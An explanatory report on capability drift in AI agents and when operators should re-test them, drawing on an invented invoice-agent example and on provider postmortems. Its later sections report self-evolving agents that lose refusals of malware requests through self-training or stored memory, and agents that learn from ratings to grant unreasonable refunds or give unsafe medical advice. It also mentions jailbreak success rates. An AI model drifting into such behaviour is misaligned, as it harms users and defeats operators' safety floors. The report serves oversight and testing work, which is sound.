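# Capability drift in AI agents and how often to re-verify them

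## What a capability check records and how the record goes out of date

An AI agent is an AI model together with the software, instructions and tools that let it carry out tasks, such as searching a database, filling in a form or writing and running code. Companies usually test an agent before using it, then rely on the result for weeks or months. During that time, the provider may replace the model, the company may rewrite the instructions or connect new tools, the agent's memory may fill with old notes, and the work may change. Capability drift is any change, up or down, in what an agent can do since its last test. Companies therefore have to judge how long they can rely on a test result before testing again.

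Researchers have written far more about testing agents than about how long the test results stay valid. In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) sorted 262 papers on validating such systems by their main concern and counted 105 on behaviour and 14 on whether evidence stays valid over time.

The harness, sometimes called a scaffold, is the software around the model that manages its prompts, tools, memory and steps. A deployment is a single running agent, made up of its model version, harness, tools, permissions and environment. A capability profile is a record of what the agent could do, how reliably, and under what conditions. A verification event is a dated test, or set of tests, whose results create or renew that profile. Staleness is how inaccurate the profile may have become since its date.

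### An invoice agent, verified on 1 March

The calculations throughout use an invented example. An accounting firm runs an agent that processes about 2,000 supplier invoices a week for its client companies. The agent reads each invoice, matches it to a purchase order and drafts a ledger entry, which a clerk approves. On 1 March the firm tests the agent on 400 past invoices whose correct entries it knows, running each invoice three times. Of the 1,200 attempts, 1,116 (93%) are correct. Four-fifths of the test invoices are standard, the same proportion as in the firm's actual work, and the agent succeeds on those 95% of the time. It succeeds 85% of the time on the rest, which are difficult (credit notes, foreign currencies, poor scans). The firm has decided not to rely on the agent if its success rate is below 90%.

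The 93% is an average over three attempts at each invoice. The agent got 352 invoices right all three times, 24 twice, 12 once and 12 never, so it got 97% of them right at least once and 88% right every time. The standard error calculated from these counts is about 1.1 percentage points, which puts the true rate on 1 March at roughly 91% to 95%. The error is larger than it would be for 1,200 different invoices, because attempts at the same invoice tend to agree and so provide less information.

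Evaluators call the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds pass@k, and the chance that all k succeed pass^k. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers from the AI company Anthropic, shows that an agent that succeeds at a task 75% of the time will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time. It will succeed at least once in three attempts about 98% of the time. Cubing the success rate to get pass^3 works for one task, but not for an average over many. Cubing the invoice agent's 93% gives 80%, but the firm observed 88% because the failures are concentrated in a few invoices.

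Best, usual and consistent performance can therefore change independently. Suppose an update spread the invoice agent's failures evenly over all invoices. The average would still be 93%, but the share right three times in a row would drop to 80%, and almost every invoice would come out right at least once. A firm that had recorded only the average would see no change. An ability that shows up in one attempt out of a hundred also barely affects the average, so best performance can change almost unnoticed. That may matter a good deal if the ability is dangerous.

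Some evidence suggests that real agents behave this way. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 five times on each task of two benchmarks. They score an agent's consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which it succeeds. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Accuracy rose markedly over the period, but reliability, which combines consistency, robustness and predictability, improved only slightly. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The evidence is narrow, with one harness per benchmark and only 26 tasks in one of the two, but it is enough to show that agents can become more accurate on average without becoming more reliable.

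### Why the deployment is the thing to test

A model's score can depend on the harness it runs in, which is the main reason to doubt that users could save money by sharing one test result per model. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran five models in several harnesses, 66 configurations in all. On 63 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, the ranking of two models reversed between harnesses. Claude Opus 5 solved 57% of the tasks in OpenHands and 30% in PI, while GPT-6 Astra solved 49% in OpenHands and 60% in PI. Some of the causes were mundane. For example, PI sets no default time limit on commands, so a command that hung could leave the agent waiting with no error message.

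Each task counted once in those scores, but agents vary from run to run. By a simple binomial estimate, Claude's 27-point fall is about three standard errors, while GPT's 11-point gain is only slightly more than one and could be chance. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) measured this variation by rerunning unchanged configurations. On 45 hard programming tasks, a rerun changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks. Swapping the harness also changed 13%, and swapping the model changed 26%. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) similarly found that, across many benchmarks, the spread between models was about five times the spread between harnesses.

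The model matters most on average, and much of what people report as harness effects may be noise. But a firm runs one particular pairing of model and harness, and Liu and Han found real effects in some pairings, with the direction depending on the model. The harness OpenCode trailed its rivals by 8 to 9 points with one model and led one of them by 14 with another. Nobody could have predicted the deficit from the model's published scores. It seems to occur because OpenCode does not prompt the model to continue answers that hit a length limit.

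Success rates are also only part of what a firm needs to know. An agent may score the same with read-only access to a test system as with live credentials, but the risks are very different.

### The Agent Reliability Profile

That contrast comes from Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft from a group around the non-profit MLCommons. It is the most developed proposal so far for what a record of this kind should contain. The profile belongs to a deployment, which they identify by its model and version, harness, tool catalogue, credentials, operating environment, accountable owner, and the time at which that configuration was in force. For a deployment D, the scope of the claim is

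S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C).

T is the autonomy tier, from T0 (the agent only reads or suggests) to T4 (it acts without approval inside limits that software enforces). O is the operating domain, which covers the use case, data, customer population, jurisdiction and consequences of failure. A⁺ and A⁻ are the permitted and prohibited kinds of action, chosen from twelve classes that range from reading data to creating further agents. C is the set of controls around the agent.

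For the invoice agent, T is T2, since a person approves every material action. O is supplier invoices for the firm's present clients. A⁺ covers reading, analysing, drafting and writing to internal records; A⁻ includes moving funds and contacting outsiders. C consists of the clerk's approval, read-only access to supplier records and a log of every tool call. The profile itself is then

P(D) = {S(D), E, F, V, I}.

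E is the evidence, and each entry records whether someone measured it, checked it against the running configuration, took it from a document, or only attested to it. F is the set of floors, pass-or-fail conditions that block the profile if any one is missed, whatever the average. The invoice agent's floors might be a success rate of at least 90% and no attempt to change a supplier's bank details. V holds the validity conditions (how long the claim lasts and which changes void it), and I identifies the issuer, method and signatures.

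The scheme is useful because every element of the scope can turn out false. For T2, for example, Hsu and colleagues would not accept a configuration that requires approval as proof that approval happens; they want evidence in the logs that reviewers take time, edit and sometimes reject. If the firm's clerk has begun to approve every entry by reflex, the deployment is really running at T3, even though the agent's software has not changed. At T3, the agent handles the whole task and a person steps in only when asked.

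Hsu and colleagues report no trials yet, and they have yet to run one of their own first tests, which is whether two institutions would describe the same deployment in the same words. Their central claim is also about an agent staying within its limits, which is narrower than how well it does the work. A capability profile in the sense used here needs a fuller E, with results by type of task and from repeated runs. They do keep their measures separate instead of combining them into one score. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) defend the same choice in *Machine Psychometrics*, arguing that a ranking hides how two systems differ.

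### How the record ages

Computer security has long had this problem. Common Criteria is an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, and *SoK* (2026), a study of how its evaluations fail, describes how its certificates go out of date. Each certificate applies to an exact version of a product. When the vendor releases a security patch, customers must either install it and stop using the certified version, or keep using that version with a known vulnerability. Administrators also loosen settings to support old client programs, or forget to restore settings they changed while troubleshooting. These changes trigger no warning, and the certificate stays the same.

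Agents have both problems, and their memory also changes with use. Mirto and colleagues name three kinds of change that weaken evidence about an agent: changes in memory and retrieved material, in tool versions and interfaces, and in the workload or surroundings. Any of these can make a claim about the agent out of date, even if the agent would still pass every test from its release.

A result's age is only a rough guide to whether it still holds, because the provider might replace the model a day after the check, or nothing relevant might change for a year. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) says that results often lose validity in jumps, and suggests that a check on a stable classifier might stay valid for years while one on an agent in a changing market might need renewal within weeks. This is a judgement, not a measurement. Even a carefully kept change log may not show when a result has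 gone out of date. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) followed a deployed agent whose performance also changed outside its recorded releases.

### Four hard cases

When present performance no longer matches the profile, the agent may have drifted, the record may have been wrong from the start, or the question may have changed. These cases need different remedies, so it is important to distinguish them. Hsu and colleagues define a deployment partly by its time and configuration, so on their account any new part strictly makes a new deployment. Here, "deployment" means the continuing service, which keeps its job while its parts change, because otherwise no deployment could drift.

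**Same weights, new tool.** In April the firm gives the invoice agent a tool for looking up exchange rates. The model's weights (its learned parameters) stay the same, but the agent now handles foreign invoices better. This is upward drift. The March record is still correct, but it describes a configuration that no longer runs. The firm also cannot assume that changing the tools will only improve the agent. In *OfficePrism*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same office tools in two forms, as a full list and through a search function. Among 50 matched configurations, the search version scored higher in 30, lower in 19 and the same in one. Some of those differences are probably noise, but the direction of the change was clearly not predictable. If the new tool paid suppliers instead, the firm would also need to ask a different question, because its test did not cover moving funds.

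Suppose instead that the configuration stays the same but the firm takes on several importers, and difficult invoices rise from a fifth of the work to half. The expected success rate becomes 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 85% = 90%, right at the firm's limit. The agent has not drifted, because it handles each kind of invoice as well as before. The record is still accurate for the old mix of work, but the firm now needs a figure for the new one. Scores fell consistently with difficulty in OfficePrism, where the simplest of three task levels had the highest score in all 124 configurations and the middle level beat the hardest in 122. Because the firm recorded results by type, it can calculate the new rate without retesting. It would have to test again if it had recorded only the overall 93%, or if the importers' invoices were difficult in ways that the March sample did not include.

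**A new model version can get the same score with different errors.** Suppose the provider releases a new version and the agent again scores 93%. If the errors have changed, this is drift, even though the recorded score is still correct. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) studies negative flips, which are cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate is the share of the old version's correct cases that the new version gets wrong. If single runs of the two versions each get 372 of the 400 invoices right, but 20 are newly wrong and 20 newly right, the negative flip rate is 20/372, or 5.4%, although the score is unchanged.

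Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, measured this with ten attempts at each of 2,000 exam questions. Accuracy rose 1.6 points between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, but 11% of questions got reliably better and 10% reliably worse. Physics lost ground, while law, psychology and economics gained. These were small models, and for a second pair Cacioli could not rule out chance as the source of the deteriorations. Single runs are a poor guide, since 13% of outcomes flipped in Liu and Han's plain reruns, so the firm should rerun the old version too before it blames the new one. The comparison is still worthwhile because a wrong cost code is a nuisance, and a wrong amount can lose the firm money. The output format can also change between models. In a small manual trial, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 wrapped its outputs in metadata objects, which can break programs that read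 them.

The March profile lists reading handwritten delivery notes as something the agent can't do. In June a clerk discovers that the agent reads them well if told to transcribe the note first. The model, harness and tools haven't changed, so the profile was already wrong when the firm made it. The firm must therefore review every decision based on that entry since 1 March. If the agent's ability had drifted instead, the firm would only need to review decisions made after the change.

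Failed tests are weak evidence of inability. Anthropic advises developers that when a leading model fails a task in all of 100 attempts, the task is more likely to be broken than the agent incapable. Results also depend heavily on elicitation, the effort that testers or users make to bring out the most a model can do. In a borderline example, the 2026 paper *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the programming tasks in SWE-bench Pro under a standard harness and 55.4% under Claude Code. An operator who moved from the standard harness to Claude Code would see drift, since the extra successes needed a part that the old deployment lacked. The clerk, by contrast, needed only a better prompt, which any user could have typed on 1 March. A safer entry in the profile would have been "read none of 30 handwritten notes under the standard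 instructions", which stays true whatever anyone finds out later.

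## Changes made by providers and operators

When the invoice agent handles an invoice, the firm's code adds its own instructions and sends both to the model's provider. The provider's software picks a server, which runs the model on particular chips and sends the answer back to the firm's code. People at either company can change any of these steps, usually without changing the model's name. Where a change happens determines who knows about it and whether a version number shows it.

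| What changes | Who knows | Does a version number show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights behind a general model name | The provider | Yes, if the operator uses or logs dated versions |
| Precision of the weights (quantization) | Whoever hosts the model | Not usually |
| Serving software and hardware | The host's engineers | No |
| Routing of requests to servers | The host, though it may overlook faults | No |
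| System prompt (standing instructions) of a ready-made agent or chatbot | The company that makes the product | Sometimes the product's number, but not the model's |
| Default reasoning effort (how long the model thinks before it answers) | The product's maker, and users who read the notice | Not the model's number, but the operator can often look up the setting |
| The operator's own prompts and code | The operator | Yes, if staff number every change |

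An unlogged change is a change in the agent that is missing from its operator's own records. Most provider changes are unlogged, and so are prompt edits that an employee makes without telling anyone.

### What a model's name leaves out

Providers often offer a model both under a general name, which is updated to point to each new version, and as dated snapshots, whose weights should stay fixed. A firm that uses the general name can get new weights overnight, though it may be able to find out afterwards. Vaughan (2026) notes in *The Silent Model Downgrade Problem* that OpenAI's API reports which model answered, but Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, does not if the user logs in with a ChatGPT account. If such a session runs long enough to use up the user's quota, Codex can switch to another model partway through, leaving the developer with no record of which model did what.

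A snapshot fixes the weights, but the provider can still change how it runs them. Quantization, for example, stores the weights as less precise numbers, which makes a model cheaper to run and can make its answers worse. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), which presents a cheap test for hidden changes, lists quantization among the things providers may change without notice. The list also includes further training, system prompts, the choice of chip, the software that runs on it, and routing.

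Changes to the service around a model can also affect an agent. *The 272K Reality* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 some Codex users found that the context window of GPT-5.6 Sol, the amount of text it can take in at once, had shrunk without notice from 353,400 tokens (pieces of text) to 258,400. In the same month, the average request time rose from 18 seconds to 59, and the slowest tenth of requests took more than 154 seconds. An agent with a two-minute timeout would have lost over a tenth of its requests, even if the model was as capable as before. The account comes from a practitioner's blog rather than from OpenAI, but a firm could check the context window and response times for itself.

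### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The best-known evidence that a model service can change under a familiar name dates from 2023, when many users were complaining that GPT-4 had got worse. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and its predecessor GPT-3.5 on eight tasks, using the same prompts and a setting that kept randomness low. GPT-4's scores included these:

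| Task | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Prime or not, with a request to think step by step | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Prime or not, without that request | 59.6% | 51.0% |
| Counting happy numbers, with the request | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Counting happy numbers, without it | 27.0% | 32.0% |
| Code that runs exactly as the model returns it | 52% | 10% |
| The same code with non-code text removed | 52% | 70% |
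| Multi-step questions, through an agent | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| US medical licensing questions | 86.6% | 82.4% |

(A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1.) GPT-3.5 often changed in the opposite direction, and its accuracy on the prime numbers rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. Chance explains little of this. When the same GPT-3.5 snapshot answered an opinion survey twice, 3% to 7% of its answers differed, compared with 27% between snapshots. Some of the change was probably deliberate. GPT-4 directly answered 21% of sensitive questions in March and 5% in June. With a popular jailbreak, a prompt meant to get around a model's refusals, the share fell from 78% to 31%.

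AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* argues that these results showed a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability. A model gets its abilities from pre-training, which takes months and which providers do not repeat. Providers then fine-tune the model regularly, which costs much less and can bring out or suppress abilities it already has. On this view, one should expect a model's behaviour to shift while its abilities stay much the same.

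The objection holds for code. The June version put its programs inside formatting marks that display code neatly on a web page but stop it from running. With the marks removed, the June version solved 35 of the 50 problems and the March version solved 26. The difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the June version was worse.

The prime-number result is harder to judge. The study's first version tested GPT-4 on 500 primes, and its score fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported. Critics tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and concluded that both versions were guessing, with the March version nearly always answering "prime" and the June version nearly always "composite". Chen and colleagues later added 500 composites, and the March version scored 84% on the mixed set. If it still got 97.6% of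 the primes right, it must have got about 70% of the composites right to average 84%, so it was not only guessing "prime". The critics had left out composites with factors below 30, which are the easiest to spot, and that probably explains why they saw no skill.

The June version called nearly every number composite, so its answers were useless. It seems to have stopped working through the problem. Both versions received the request to think step by step, but the average answer shrank from 638 characters in March to 4 in June. The happy-number results are better evidence for this explanation. The June version did slightly better than the March version without the request but far worse with it, because the request raised the March version's score by 57 points and the June version's by only 3. These results fit a model that could still do the work but no longer did it when users asked in that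 way. Showing that the ability was gone would require getting the June version to write out its steps and seeing it still fail.

For an operator, the distinction affects the remedy more than the damage. Software that ran GPT-4's code directly would have gone from working half the time to a tenth of the time, but a line of code to strip out the marks would have fixed it. The change went the other way for the agent in the table, which was built with the LangChain toolkit. In March, GPT-4 sometimes found the right answer but didn't write it in the format the toolkit expected, so the agent returned an error. Both cases count as capability drift, because it is a property of the whole deployment.

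In 2023 a careful operator could have compared the two snapshots before switching, though AI as Normal Technology pointed out that OpenAI kept old snapshots for only a few months. But operators had no explanation of what had changed. The software developer Simon Willison doubted that GPT-4 was getting worse, but he thought the missing release notes might be "the biggest story here" (Willison, 2023).

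### Three bugs at Anthropic in 2025

A snapshot would not have helped with the faults described in Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (17 September 2025), because they came from changes to the systems that ran the models rather than to the weights.

The first bug was in routing. On 5 August, Anthropic began sending some requests for its model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a coming version with a longer context window. This affected about 0.8% of requests at first. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Some users were affected much more than others, because if a user's first request went to a wrong server, the follow-ups were likely to go there too.

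Where a firm bought access also mattered. On Amazon's cloud service the share peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google's it stayed below 0.0004%. Two firms using the same model version could have had quite different results in the same month, which is a good reason to record the access route in a capability profile.

The second bug began on 25 August with a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. An English answer might contain a Thai word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. It affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

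The third bug shows that a model's behavior can change for reasons operators cannot see. A model chooses each token from a list of probabilities. Anthropic's TPUs calculated some of these at 16-bit precision and some at 32-bit, so different steps could rank different tokens as most likely, and the most likely token was sometimes dropped. Engineers had found a workaround in December 2024. In late August 2025 they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. This exposed a deeper fault in a fast, approximate method for finding the most likely tokens. The method sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and configurations, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the bug on Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it on two other models, but could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4.

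Users began to complain in early August, and Anthropic opened its investigation late in the month. Anthropic gives several reasons for the delay. It had relied too much on noisy evaluations, and its evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The three bugs also caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to a single cause.

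This is partly because the first fault was small. If the invoice agent had been running on Sonnet 4 in early August, the routing bug would have reached about 16 of its 2,000 invoices a week. Even if the agent had got all 16 wrong, its success rate would have dropped by only 0.7 points, less than the standard error of the firm's own test.

Anthropic went back to an exact method of choosing tokens and added checks for unexpected characters. It also developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers. This last change is probably the most important, because a test on a separate, correctly configured server cannot find a routing fault. According to *Model output quality* (2025), an incident report on Anthropic's status page, the company had found the root causes by 12 September.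 Operators did not get the details until six weeks after the first bug appeared.

### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

The best-documented case of 2026 occurred in a different layer, the harness. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from 23 April, traces a month of complaints to three changes in the company's harness, which affected Claude Code and two related products. The API was unaffected, so a firm running the same models in its own harness would have seen no change.

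On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In its tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. Anthropic announced the change in a message inside the program, but most users kept the new default, and many complained that the agent seemed less intelligent. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. Fortune (2026) reported that in early February the company had also introduced "adaptive thinking", which lets the model decide how much reasoning a task needs.

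The second change was a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation as a record of why the model took each step. From 26 March, the program was supposed to clear old reasoning once if a session had been idle for more than an hour. Instead, it cleared the reasoning on every turn after such a pause. The agent kept working but gradually lost the record of its reasons, and users saw it repeat itself and choose odd tools. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April, in version 2.1.101.

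On 16 April, the day it released Opus 4.7, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final answer. Several weeks of internal tests had found no harm. A broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one test for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April. Anyone who compared the new model with the old one in Claude Code that week was therefore measuring the combined effect of both changes.

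Anthropic's tests again missed these problems at first. Many of its staff used a different build of Claude Code from the public one, and two unrelated experiments hid the reasoning bug from engineers who tried to reproduce it. The bug also got past human and automated code reviews. It appeared only after an agent had been idle for an hour, which happens in few tests. The drop caused by the new instruction was missed because it was small. At the usual 5% significance level, the accounting firm, which used 400 invoices in its March test, would need about 1,350 in each of two independent tests to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 93% to 90%.

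Afterwards Anthropic promised to have more staff use the exact public build of Claude Code, and to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt. Changes that might make the agent less capable will now go out gradually, after a waiting period.

Both accounts come from Anthropic, and outsiders cannot fully check the causes. The company wrote in 2025 that it never lowers a model's quality because of demand, time of day or server load, and in 2026 that it never intentionally degrades its models. Lowering the default effort doesn't quite contradict this, since the model was the same and users could turn the effort back up. But Anthropic deliberately accepted slightly worse results for shorter waits, and an operator's February test profile of Claude Code would have been out of date by mid-March.

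### When there is no single cause

In the autumn of 2025, users complained that Codex was getting worse, and a team at OpenAI spent a week looking for the reason. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found several small problems rather than one large one. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, so the team took it out of service. A bug that could make the model switch languages mid-sentence affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Codex also summarises long conversations and starts again from the summary. Accuracy fell with each summary, and a growing share of sessions used them. The team also removed more than 60 feature flags (switches that turn parts of a program on or off) just to reduce the number of possible causes.

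One change came from users, who had connected more outside tools to the agent over time. Tibo recommends simple setups and short conversations. An operator who adds a tool every few weeks can therefore cause a slow decline in performance and blame the provider, particularly if nobody has recorded when each tool was added.

System prompts are probably the easiest layer to change, because a few new lines take effect without retraining. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which a rogue employee or a bad update put a modified system prompt into service for Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. If an employee changes the prompt without permission, even the provider's records may not show it at first.

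### What an operator can plan for

An operator can schedule a test around any change it makes itself or hears about in advance. The accounting firm can run its 400 invoices before it releases a new prompt, moves to a new snapshot or installs a new version of a ready-made harness. It can also run the old and new configurations side by side until the provider withdraws the old snapshot.

The firm can control some other changes by choosing settings itself. It can request a dated snapshot, set the reasoning effort explicitly, write its own system prompt and keep its harness on a fixed version. It can also log the model name and the number of tokens in each response. In 2026 a Codex user who posts as vguptaa45 on the code-sharing site GitHub noticed from such counts that GPT-5.5 stopped reasoning at exactly 516 tokens suspiciously often. That pattern would have been a good reason to run a test,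 although it does not show what the cause was or that the answers were worse.

Pinning an agent to one version also preserves that version's faults. A firm that had pinned a Claude Code release from early April 2026 would have kept the reasoning bug after users who updated had received the fix.

The firm has no such control over routing, chips or serving software. It does not know when these change, so it cannot schedule tests around the changes, and a temporary fault may begin and end between two tests. A firm using Sonnet 4 could have tested its agent on 1 August and 1 October 2025, got the same result both times, and missed the weeks of worse performance in between.

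In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) treats silent updates by a provider as a distinct type of failure. Bajaj classes 53% of 36 publicly verifiable failures, drawn from AI systems of all kinds, as silent, meaning they came to light only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. The sample is small and excludes failures that nobody discovered, so the figure is not a good guide to how common silent failures are. Operators can make more use of Bajaj's finding that most failures in the group that includes silent provider updates were detectable in principle, but nobody had set up the measurement that would have caught them. The accounting firm's clerk already corrects the agent's wrong entries every week, so the firm could use the number of corrections as a measurement if somebody counted them.

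## Changes that come from the agent's own use

Suppose the accounting firm lets its invoice agent keep notes. Whenever the clerk corrects an entry, the agent writes down what it got wrong, and the harness adds that note to the prompt when a similar invoice arrives. After a month the agent is working from several hundred notes that did not exist on 1 March, even though the provider has changed nothing and nobody at the firm has edited the agent's code or prompt.

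Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, describe an agent of this kind as four parts that can change, θ = (M, mem, T, W). These are the model, the memory, the tools and the workflow, which is the sequence of steps a task passes through. After task i, an update rule f produces the agent that will face the next task:

θᵢ₊₁ = f(θᵢ, τᵢ, rᵢ).

Here τ is the record of what the agent did and r is the feedback on it. For the invoice agent, r is the clerk's correction, and only mem changes.

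*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) calls an agent self-evolving only if some measure of success guides its changes, the changes outlast the session, and the agent makes them without a person approving each one. This definition is too narrow for re-verification because it excludes an agent that simply stores every conversation, even though stored text can also enter the prompt and change the next answer. The model's version number does not reveal these changes. The agents in *From Memory to Skills* (2026), for example, build up memory and reusable skills while the underlying model stays the same.

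Shao and colleagues ran experiments on all four parts. They mostly measured whether an agent refused harmful requests and avoided harmful actions, not whether it got better at its work. Their results are therefore more relevant to the floors in a capability profile, such as never changing a supplier's bank details, than to its success rates.

| What changed | Agents and measure | Before | After |
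|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Absolute-Zero Coder 7B: refusals of 160 malware requests | 31.3% | 0.6% |
| Model | Absolute-Zero Coder 14B: same measure | 32.5% | 5.0% |
| Model | SEAgent: unsafe actions completed, 140 computer tasks | 39.5% | 55.3% |
| Memory | SE-Agent: refusals of the malware requests | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Memory | Seven models with AgentNet's memory: unsafe answers, 40 cases | 0% | 71.8% on average |
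| Tools | Eight models: unsafe outcomes after making a tool, 25 cases | No figure | 65.5% on average |
| Tools | Six models: refusals to adopt malicious code, 371 cases | No figure | 0.3% to 7.3% |
| Workflow | AFlow: refusals of the malware requests | 36.3% | 5.6% |

### Self-training

In the Absolute-Zero method, a model invents coding tasks, attempts them, and adjusts its weights according to whether its answers run correctly. Solving one task therefore changes the weights it uses for all later tasks, including those unrelated to code.

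Shao and colleagues compared four Qwen2.5 models before and after this training. On three general safety tests, the share of safe answers fell for every model, by 3 to 12 percentage points. Some of these drops could be chance. For instance, the smaller base model fell from 64.0% to 59.5% on 400 requests, which is little more than one standard error. But the share fell in all twelve comparisons, and the two coding models almost entirely stopped refusing malware requests. The smaller coding model refused 50 of 160 such requests before the training and one afterward.

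SEAgent, which operates a computer with mouse and keyboard, trains itself on tasks built around its recent failures. After training, the share of cases in which it completed unsafe actions rose from 18% to 71% for phishing websites but fell from 44% to 13% for CAPTCHAs. Each category has only about 14 cases, so the total is more reliable than the rate for either category.

Shao and colleagues trained two models for 200 steps, tested them every ten, and found that safety declined gradually. A round of extra safety training then brought the smaller base model from 59.5% back up to 62.75%, still below its original 64%. A firm that rents its model through an API will rarely have this problem, since the provider holds the weights, but it is much more likely to have an agent with a memory.

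### Stored memory

SE-Agent is a coding agent that writes down strategies from its past work. Shao and colleagues had it work through 50 ordinary programming problems in three rounds, then included its notes in the prompt with malware requests. Its refusals fell from 159 of 160 to 87. Graders counted 33 of the other cases as successful attacks, and in the remaining 40 the agent neither refused nor succeeded.

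The agent with notes also received a longer prompt, which encouraged it to use the notes to complete the task. That instruction, or the length alone, might have caused some of the change.

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmless web and household tasks, let them store what they had learned, and then tested them on harmful requests. Unsafe behaviour rose for all seven models on all three benchmarks. To check whether longer prompts caused the rise, the researchers replaced the stored experience with extra detail in the instructions, keeping the prompt the same length. On one web benchmark, GPT-4o carried out 37% of harmful requests with no memory, 51% with memory and 38% with the extra detail. The other models tested this way showed a similar pattern, so the content of the memories was probably responsible.

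Their explanation is that an agent with many memories of completed tasks has many examples of going ahead and none of declining. Adding memories of refusals kept unsafe behaviour down, but the agent then failed more harmless tasks.

Some of the harm also came from greater competence. Zhao and colleagues read the cases where memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In up to 39% of them, depending on the model and benchmark, the memory had mainly fixed the format of the agent's output, which let the agent finish a task it had previously failed. An operator who tested only ordinary work would have recorded an improvement.

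An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from its memory when the feedback is bad. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each case, the agent had memories of six past experiences, three successes and three failures, in which a questionable action had tended to earn good ratings. One medical agent, following what had worked before, reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. Without the memories, none of the seven models tested gave an unsafe answer.

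The researchers wrote these memories to mislead, so the 71.8% measures how easily an agent can learn a bad habit, not how often it will. They also let one agent build its own memory over 100 rounds with simulated customers, testing it on ten questions every ten rounds. Its behavior was steady until round 60, then abruptly got worse. In the logs, the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as the way to please customers. This was a single run with few questions, but in that run a test from round 50 would have been out of date by round 60.

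Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, repeated the 40 cases with eleven newer models. Some of these researchers had also worked on the original study, so this is not an independent replication. In customer service, ten of the eleven models gave unsafe answers in 90% to 100% of cases with the memories, and almost none without them. Finance was less affected, at 0% to 60%. In sales, most models gave unsafe answers in 40% to 80% of cases even without memories, so less of the final rate was due to memory. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe answers in any setting. Susceptibility therefore depends on the model, and a firm that switches models could introduce the problem without changing the agent's memories.

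Warnings in the prompt did not protect reliably. Shao and colleagues told agents to treat memories as references, not rules, which cut the average unsafe rate from 71.8% to 51.4%. When Liu and colleagues tried a warning, GPT-5.2's rate fell from 100% to zero in sales but stayed at 100% in customer service, and two other models got worse in sales.

It is less clear that the harm from bad memories grows with use. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo et al., 2026) planted misleading notes among correct ones in agents' memory and followed the agents through three rounds of related tasks, saving each answer to memory. On plain questions, DeepSeek-V3.2 gave unsafe answers 84% of the time in the first round and 81% in the third. When simulated users praised risky shortcuts, the rate rose from 85% to 89%. The increase was clearer on tasks that used tools, even without this feedback, and GPT-4o's rate rose from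 82% to 92%. Most of the harm was present in the first round, so a firm should probably worry more about what gets into the memory than about how long it has been there.

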